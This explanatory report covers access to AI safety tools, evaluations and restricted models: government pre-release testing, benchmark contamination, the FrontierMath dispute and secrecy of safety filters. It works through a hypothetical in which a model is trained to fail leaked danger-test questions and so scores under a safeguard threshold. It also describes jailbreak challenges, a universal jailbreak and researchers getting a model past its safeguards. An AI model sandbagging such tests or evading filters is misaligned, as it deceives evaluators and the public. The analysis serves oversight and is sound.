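# Who gets access to AI developers' safety tools, evaluations and restricted models

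## What do AI developers hold back, and from whom?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the most capable AI models and sell access to them to the public, but they keep back some of the software that makes the models safer, some of the tests that show what the models can do, and some of the models themselves. Rival companies, governments, researchers and security specialists all want access to what is held back, and for years each developer handled their requests case by case. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as a sign that a small group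 of national-security officials is taking over decisions about who may use such models.

### Tools, tests and models

A *safety tool* is software, data or a method that people use to make a model safer or to check it. Examples include classifiers that detect dangerous requests, monitors that watch a model at work and programs that audit it. An early example is a dataset that OpenAI published in May 2019, with about 250,000 text samples for each version and setting of its language model GPT-2. Other researchers could use it to train programs that tell machine-written text from human writing. A safety tool is called a *safeguard* when it operates around a model that customers are using. One example is a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

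An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It consists of tasks, a way of scoring them and often a threshold that triggers a decision. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one called DualChem. The company Scale AI built it with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models (called CAISI until 2026). DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The questions are a *held-out test set*, which developers do not get and so cannot train models on.

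*Privileged access* means access to a model beyond what ordinary customers get, whether earlier, deeper or without safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has it. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months building a simulated company network for models to attack, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help. The model ran without any of the usual safeguards against assisting an attack. With them on, a failure would have been hard to interpret, because a tester cannot easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing. For the same reason, testers often ask for a *helpful-only model*, one its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

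Access varies in depth as well as timing. With *black-box* access, a tester sends queries and reads the outputs, as any customer does. *Grey-box* access also shows the tester some of the model's internals, such as the activity in its layers as it processes a request. *White-box* access opens all the internals and lets the tester retrain the model. The internals include the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an *open-weight model*, and cannot recall the copies afterwards.

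### Who wants access, and what for

Competing companies could use a developer's safety tools on their own products, or test its models for faults that its staff had missed. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly gave each other access to less-restricted versions of their models for this kind of testing, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. A competitor could also use such access for *distillation*, which is training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

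Independent evaluators want to check developers' claims. METR, a non-profit research group, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with the raw "chains of thought" in which the models work through a problem. Most testing before a release is more rushed. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists several cases in which evaluators had one to two weeks. In late 2026 OpenAI promised METR and three other organisations broader access, covering unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

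Vetted defenders are organisations that a developer has approved to use a restricted model to find and fix software weaknesses. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known scheme for giving them access.

A developer's home government, which for most of these companies is the United States, wants to know how a model could affect national security before it is released to the public. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, gives another purpose in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which is to understand the state of international AI competition. Regulators elsewhere need access to enforce their own laws. The EU's AI Office has statutory powers to request documents and evaluate general-purpose models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator.

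Allied governments want warning of dangers to their own citizens and networks, but their access to new models is less secure than the UK's record of testing suggests. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By 12 October a British minister had said that AISI would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

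Rival states might use safety tools to prevent accidents with their own models, but they might use almost anything else they were given to catch up or to attack. Refusing them privileged access does not stop them from using models on general sale. According to Anthropic, whose account RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

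The table shows who usually gets what at the end of 2026. It covers only announced arrangements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers tend to grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The column on safety tools is the least certain, because announcements of testing agreements focus on models and seldom mention sharing classifiers or monitors.

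| Recipient | Safety tools | Evaluations | Privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | What the developer publishes | Published results; one exchange of tests in 2025 | Rare and temporary |
| Independent evaluators | A view of monitoring systems, at OpenAI | Internal evaluation data, at OpenAI; evaluators also bring their own tests | Unreleased models, often for a week or two; longer and deeper under OpenAI's new agreements |
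| Vetted defenders | What the developer publishes | Published results | Restricted models for finding and repairing software flaws |
| Home government (US) | Joint research on reducing risks; no announced handover | Runs its own tests and gives the developer feedback | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Other regulators (EU) | Power to request information and documents | Power to run tests or appoint experts to do so | Legal power to require it; developers reluctant |
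| Allied governments (UK) | No announced handover | Runs its own tests and publishes some findings | Models before release, some without safeguards; disputed by the White House in September 2026 |
| Rival states | What the developer publishes | Published results | None announced |

### From GPT-2 to government testing

The practice of withholding models for safety dates to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic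 specialists reacted mostly negatively and that some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI then carried out a *staged release*, publishing increasingly large versions of the model. They had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The gaps gave its staff time to look for harm before releasing the next version. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions, either under a legal agreement that barred commercial use or through a secure interface. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported minimal evidence of misuse over the nine months. They had found some discussion of misuse on public forums, mostly from people with little technical skill.

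That is weak evidence that staged release works as a protection. Solaiman and colleagues concede that the monitoring could not cover state-backed groups, and a quiet nine months is equally consistent with the model never having been very dangerous. OpenAI also did not control the timetable alone, since students at Brown University built and published a similar model before the last stage, partly to prove that it could be done. In a later staged release, the image generator Stable Diffusion was to be available through a hosted service before its weights were released, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

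Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that OpenAI asked the wrong question about GPT-2 when it considered which pieces of information to publish. In his view, publishing only some of the information about a technology can't allow its good uses while preventing its bad ones, because recipients know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either couldn't use it or found substitute code online and could use it fully. Developers who share information also can't take it back or stop recipients from passing it on.

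Under what Shevlane calls *structured access*, outsiders can use a model without having a copy of it. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and provides a controlled interface. *Use controls*, such as vetting, usage rules and query limits, govern who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. The developer can also watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered since 2020 only through such an interface. He also thought outside scientists could study a model's internals by sending the developer an analysis program, which the developer could run and return the results.

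Governments gained access two years later. In June 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had given its newest model to the UK institute for testing before launch, which Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called a rare move. That August the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. In October, according to NIST, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before its release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The public now learns little about such tests. In November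 2026 Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Why withhold?

Developers and governments have four reasons for withholding, and a single decision often has more than one. Shevlane attributes the decision to offer GPT-3 through an interface partly to commercial motives and partly to worry that an open release would help people mass-produce disinformation. Separating the reasons is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

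OpenAI's stated reason in 2019 was to prevent misuse. That reason applies to anything that would help someone do harm, such as a model that can break into networks and perhaps a test whose answer key amounts to instructions. It is a strong reason not to publish something, but a much weaker reason not to share it with a laboratory that has a good record and can prevent leaks.

The need to keep a test or safeguard effective can also justify secrecy about material that is harmless in itself. If test questions end up in a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them. Scale's head of policy gave this as the reason for holding out DualChem's data, saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. In such cases, the tester withholds material from the developer. Similarly, someone who knows exactly what a filter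 catches can look for wording it misses. These concerns don't justify hiding a model's score or the existence of a filter.

Trade secrets are the training methods, data and designs that a competitor could copy. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential. They point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. An auditor might read a document on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement and publish only a conclusion. Trade secrecy is therefore mostly a reason to set conditions on access, and only sometimes a reason to refuse it.

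A developer may also restrict access to keep its lead over competitors, or a government may want access restricted to keep its country's lead. Vetting and contracts do not address this concern, because a rival could benefit even if no secret leaks and nobody misuses what was shared. Early access can itself be an advantage worth protecting. RUSI observes that a company close to the US government may gain an edge in winning contracts. Companies have little reason to disclose this motive, and outsiders should be cautious about inferring it, because a decision that protects a lead may also have been made for safety.

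People who want more sharing begin with the weakness of self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) acknowledges that outside tests protect against blind spots. Sharing can also make competitors safer, since a tool that works on one company's model may protect the customers of another. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expected to publish less over time, but expected sharing safety research to become more important. Fairness is another concern. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how structured access can reach a wide range of researchers without entrenching the inequalities among them, and countries outside the United States could raise a similar one. On accountability, RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access,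 by what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those left out. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that his scheme would concentrate power in the developers' hands. He answered that open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over what anyone else does with it, and that the public gets such a say only if governments or independent bodies set the rules of access.

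## Should tests of dangerous capabilities be kept secret?

Testers have three reasons to keep a test's questions secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, a developer can use them to train a model to get the score it wants, and some, above all in biology, could help someone do harm. But when the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are sound, the scoring is right or the threshold makes sense. This is a substantial drawback, because audits in 2026 found errors in a large share of the problems in some of the best-known AI tests.

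### What a leak does to a score

Suppose that a share *c* of a test's questions has leaked into a model's training data. The model gets a share *m* of the leaked questions right and a share *p* of the others, and *p* is its true score. The score that a tester observes is then

*c·m* + (1 − *c*)·*p*

If 30% of the questions have leaked, and the model gets 95% of those and 40% of the rest right, its score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 56.5%. The test overstates the model's ability by 16.5 percentage points. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this is a false alarm, which may delay a harmless model but puts nobody at risk.

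A score that is too low is a more serious error. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to get a low score on a danger test, and could train the model to fail the questions that have leaked. If a model's true score is 60%, half the questions have leaked, and its developer has trained it to get only 20% of those right, it scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40, or 40%. Under a rule that requires extra safeguards for any model scoring 50% or more, this model would not need them, even though it still has the capabilities the test was meant to detect. With the same numbers, the score falls below 50% once slightly more than a quarter of the questions have leaked.

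Tests of what a model refuses to do have a similar weakness, even when the developer means well. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 biology prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user sends them, and answer the other 144. A developer that trains on the prompts will raise its model's refusal rate, but the model may still answer similar requests that are worded differently. Marshall and colleagues call this "benchmark-aware training", and they withheld some prompts to detect it. If a model refuses a much larger share of the prompts its developer has seen than of the withheld ones, its score is misleading. This check is useful when scores change quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in one run and 73.5% in a later one, which Marshall and colleagues attribute to changes in its safeguards after release.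 The overall rate alone does not show how far the improvement extends beyond the test prompts.

The best-documented accidental leak involves SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI published in August 2024. It has 500 problems from public software projects, each with the fix that a programmer originally wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. In one case, Google's model needed only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's release notes. The experiment is good evidence that *c*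 was above zero for all three companies, but it does not measure *c*, so nobody can use the formula to calculate the true scores.

### Questions that could do harm

Some biology tests are kept secret only to stop models from memorising the answers. One example is VirBench, which tests how well AI systems retrieve data on viruses. According to *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), its makers publish the code for running it but, for this reason, share the full dataset only on request.

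Other tests would be risky to publish even if no developer ever trained on them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations. Marshall and colleagues consider requests from organisations with a record in AI safety research. *BioDisclose* (2026) sets out a more detailed policy, under which applicants must state their purpose, affiliation and how they will handle the data, and agree not to pass the material on or use it to make models more capable. They may get only the part of the test that their research needs. Each item's value for auditing is weighed against the extra risk of misuse.

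Who should be kept from seeing a test depends on why it is secret. Contamination is a reason to keep questions from developers, but only until the test is no longer used. If the questions are hazardous, the public should not see them even years later, but developers are among the people with the best reason to see them, because they need to know what their own models will answer. Since the companies that most need a hazardous test could also train on it, sharing most of the questions with developers and holding back the rest, as Marshall and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise.

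Results can be sensitive too. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from biology evaluations into what to tell the public, what to tell only trusted experts, and what to keep private. It generally recommends publishing high-level findings, unless a finding confirms a specific new threat or a weakness in a model that someone could exploit. The exception is sensible, but the companies that apply it also have a commercial interest in not publishing bad results.

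Marshall and colleagues published refusal rates by model on a public tracker. Among the 52 models they tested, the rates for dangerous prompts differed by more than 90 percentage points, and at least one model answered the vast majority of those prompts. A person with bad intentions could use the tracker to pick a permissive model, but could also find one by trying several. Developers and regulators would find it much harder to make a fair comparison without the tracker.

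Much of the evidence on biological risk is not public, and the US government's classified benchmark is an extreme example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence is often classified, and that other information stays private because of confidentiality agreements and fear of drawing attention to promising ways to make a weapon. Most outside experts therefore have to judge the risk without some of the best evidence.

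### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified also looked for errors in the test. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the scoring required details that a correct solution need not have, and in 18.8% it checked for features not mentioned in the problem.

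The reviewed problems were ones on which a model had trouble, not a random sample, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole test. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were found to be faulty, and there may be more among those that nobody reviewed. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the flaws caused correct work to be marked wrong, which understates a model's coding ability. Flaws of this kind in a test of dangerous capabilities would make a dangerous model look safe.

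OpenAI told developers to switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 200 tasks and human engineers identified 249.

Anyone can look at those tasks and dispute OpenAI's judgement, but outsiders cannot do this with most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checks, the figure rose to 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

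Secrecy may not be to blame for the errors in FrontierMath, since SWE-bench Verified was public and its faults also went without a full audit for about a year and a half. Publishing a test allows outsiders to check it, but someone still has to do so, and a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days. Models may be reducing that work. OpenAI observes that they can now inspect problems in depth and make faults easier to find, which should help the owner of a private test as much as anyone. Secrecy does, however, leave everyone else dependent on the owner to look for errors and admit them.

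### The FrontierMath dispute

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who has seen a test. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote its problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss problems by email or use certain online editors. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which it claimed scored about 25% on the test, and a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, started a dispute in early 2025. It reported that many contributors had not known about the funding, and that most people seemed to have assumed that only Epoch would run the test.

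Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. The statement gives no price, but a LessWrong commenter estimated from pay rates in job advertisements that the whole project had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

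Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch initially wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder or disclosing OpenAI's access. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later conceded that it could still have told every contributor that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu also wrote as if the held-out set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet verified the 25% score.

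There was no evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide the model's development, Glazer thought the score was genuine, and Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to train on them. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would be worth much, because outsiders could not easily check it and people often do not notice what they are training on.

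But a company can gain from a test without training on it. Several commenters pointed out that OpenAI could run FrontierMath as often as it liked on small experimental models and keep whatever changes raised the score. Other companies could not do this because Epoch did not give them the problems. This seems the more serious complaint, since a promise not to train on the problems does not address it.

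Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. OpenAI also paid for a harder set of problems, Tier 4, but Epoch withheld both the questions and the answers for part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, by the release of GPT-5.4 OpenAI had all 290 problems in the easier tiers, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4.

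Comparing scores on the held-out problems with scores on the rest is a direct check for contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the easier problems that were held out, which is the pattern a leak would produce. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model also did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

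These figures show no sign of large-scale cheating, but a modest effect could easily go undetected. With only 53 held-out solutions in the easier tiers, a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. The comparisons also predate the June 2026 corrections, so they included some faulty problems. Holding out a problem does not help if its answer is already public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author had not known about.

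### Publishing part of a test

The simplest compromise is to publish a sample and keep the rest private. Epoch has published twelve FrontierMath problems. If it had drawn them at random from the original set, about five would have been faulty, and anyone who worked through them would have noticed. Readers can't learn how common faults are from a sample the owner picked for quality, so testers should choose at random where the questions are harmless.

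Keeping the remainder private is difficult. ARC Prize, which tests models on puzzles, calls one of its question sets "semi-private". It does not publish the questions, but it has to send them to developers' servers to test commercial models, and a developer could in principle recover them from its logs. Avoiding this requires a way to run the test without revealing the questions to the developer or the model itself to the tester.

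Testers can also publish old questions after replacing them. Outsiders can then check past scores, but too late to affect any release that depended on those scores. Epoch AI instead published a test of 68 maths problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned the solutions. For later models, Epoch can drop any problem that someone solved before the training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This would be a poor design for a biology test, because a model that passed it would have produced new dangerous knowledge.

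Marker strings, also called canary strings, are unique sequences of characters that testers put in a dataset. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model later produces the string, it has probably trained on the test. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out the method's main weakness, that it relies on developers to look for the strings and act on them. It doesn't stop a developer that wants a better score from training on the test. It also misses copies that lack the string, such as the original software fixes behind SWE-bench Verified, which were public before the test existed. OpenAI recommends password protection for datasets as well as strict filtering.

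Testers can publish their methods even when they can never release the questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests so that readers can judge what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected its decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard. These reports were among the most detailed of that spring, but all three had gaps.

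An independent evaluator can fill some of the gaps left by keeping tests secret. SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, discloses which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and how long it had access to the model. Developers see its reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio keeps control of the analysis. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the measures and criteria themselves, instead of only confirming the company's choices, and to protect those criteria against gaming. Under their proposal, the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would see the full report.

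## Do safety tools work better when their details are secret?

A developer can usually publish how it built a safety tool, and roughly what the tool blocks, without weakening it much. Secrecy is more useful for unfixed weaknesses and for details that would let an attacker practise in private or avoid detection. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's reports on its own filters and from a long dispute over a US government cipher.

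### A principle from cryptography

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that sender and receiver share. His reason was that enemies capture equipment and bribe clerks. An army that loses a key can choose another within minutes, but if its security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, it has to replace the whole system. Cryptographers still follow *Kerckhoffs's principle* and prefer designs that strangers have tried to break for years. They distrust *security through obscurity*, which is protection that depends on outsiders not knowing how a system works.

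The principle fits AI safeguards badly. A classifier that detects dangerous requests has no key. Its boundary between safe and dangerous requests depends on all of its weights together, and a developer can't replace it in minutes when someone finds a gap.

An attacker can also search for a classifier's gaps by sending it requests. Each request that it blocks or lets through gives the attacker information about where the boundary lies, unlike a wrong guess at the key of a good cipher, which gives no hint of which guess would be closer.

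Safeguards are also slow to repair. The US order against Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier within 18 days. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly flagged more routine coding requests. Anthropic considers flaws in ordinary software easier to find and patch than gaps in a model's safeguards.

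People who favour openness reply that attackers can look for gaps without documents by sending requests to the product like anyone else. They argue that public scrutiny therefore mostly finds weaknesses attackers would have found anyway, and gives the developer a chance to repair them first. When repairs are slow, an early warning is more valuable, but publishing a weakness before the repair is ready is also more dangerous.

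### The Data Encryption Standard

The best-known test of these arguments is a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s for the US National Bureau of Standards, which wanted to protect sensitive but unclassified data. The bureau published the whole algorithm in 1975 and adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. But IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), which the bureau had consulted, did not explain the numbers in eight small tables, called *S-boxes*, that scramble the data.

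Outside cryptographers suspected that the NSA had put a back door in the tables to read other people's messages. They also objected to the 56-bit key length, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys, few enough for a rich government to try them all. In 1978, a Senate committee found no improper involvement by the NSA, but the reasons for the tables stayed secret, so critics could not check them.

Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published *differential cryptanalysis*, a method that tracks how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. It broke several ciphers easily but was surprisingly weak against DES, where an attacker would need about 140 trillion messages of their own choosing. Small changes to DES's tables would have made it far more vulnerable.

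Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained this in 1994. IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its design reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead in codebreaking.

The secrecy therefore protected the attack but did not make DES any stronger. The secrecy lasted about 16 years, and how much the NSA gained from it is not public. It also harmed other defenders. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a faster alternative to DES, which was highly vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. Designers who knew of the attack could have guarded against it.

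The secrecy also made people trust the government less. Suspicion of the tables lasted almost two decades and was unfounded, but the complaint about the key was correct. In 1998, a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days. Critics had spotted this real weakness early because it was in the part of the design they could see. NIST, the bureau's successor, held an open competition from 1997 to 2000 to replace DES, in which teams published their designs and tried to break one another's. Many cryptographers who had suspected a back door in DES had more confidence in the winner.

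DES is a good argument for publishing a design, but a weaker one for publishing every known attack. It also shows that a defender who keeps an attack secret may be protecting its own advantage. An AI company that knows of a weakness in its competitors' models could be in a similar position.

### What Anthropic publishes about its filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains filters to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write a *constitution*, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generates many example requests and answers for each kind, and other programs translate and reword them. The developers train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score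 passes a threshold.

The prototype refused about 44% of all traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. In an automated test, this version reduced the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. It starts with a *linear probe*, a very cheap classifier that reads the activity inside the protected model. If *a* is that activity as a list of numbers, the probe calculates

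*z* = *w·a* + *b*

where *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and a higher *z* means that the exchange looks more dangerous. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's.

In a month-long trial, the filter ran in the background on real traffic and flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries and reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the share of all queries, so the share wrongly flagged can't be higher than 0.05% and may be lower. When they rebuilt the older type of system for comparison, it refused 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from changes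 other than the new type of system.

Anthropic has been much more cautious with its newer models. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten constitution reduced such switches for biology by about 85% in August. Anthropic did not publish the new constitution. It also did not say how many dangerous requests the new filter misses, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up for convenience.

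The earlier disclosures revealed more. Sharma and colleagues published the constitutions from their experiments but omitted "certain details to preserve system security". Cunningham and colleagues give the training formulas and the weighting of the two scores. They don't give the values of the thresholds, only their effects, such as a 0.1% refusal rate on a public set of conversations. OpenAI has disclosed a similar outline of its biology filter, in which a fast classifier picks out biology questions for closer checking.

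### What attackers found

Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets a model past its safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. In the first programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and Anthropic told them how the system was built. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but participants did find a fault that reading the design would not have revealed. The surrounding software kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it.

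A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, over more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days, but on the last two days of the challenge four entrants cleared all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The invited test and the public challenge used different questions, so the difference in results doesn't prove that a larger crowd finds more. It does show that a clean result from thousands of hours of invited testing doesn't guarantee that a system is secure.

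The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automatic grader told entrants at once whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious users and updated the classifiers.

Further testing exposed two broad kinds of weakness in the first design, which judged questions and answers separately, so the successor reads them together. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the successor and no universal jailbreak. They had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older type of system. At that rate they would have found three or four in the successor, so finding one is only weak evidence that it is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also report that testers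 in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but outside experts later found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

A successful jailbreak usually gives an attacker less than the model's full ability, whereas breaking a cipher reveals the whole message. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on a set of hard science questions reduced the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. They worry, however, that attackers will find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

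### Which details are worth hiding?

These results support a rough division of safety tools by how much an attacker gains from seeing them.

| Detail | What an attacker gains | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Training method and general design | Little | Papers with formulas and results |
| Interpretability software, for studying a model's internals | Little without access to those internals | Methods for building probes |
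| List of what a filter should block | Little, since users can find out by asking | Detailed for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter |
| Exact thresholds | More, if the attacker can also see the scores | Their effect, without the values |
| Monitoring rules | A way to avoid notice | The existence of monitoring |
| A working copy of the filter | Unlimited practice that the developer can't see | Some open-weight filters |
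| An unrepaired weakness | A working attack | Little until after the repair |

The evidence that safety tools can work without secrecy is strongest for their general design. Participants in Anthropic's first programme knew the design and still failed, but Anthropic had told all of them about it, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. A fair test would give one group the design, another the design and the thresholds, and a third neither, then compare how long each took to find a weakness. Disclosure has also let other developers use the method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual filter built from a constitution, and the filter's makers released its weights.

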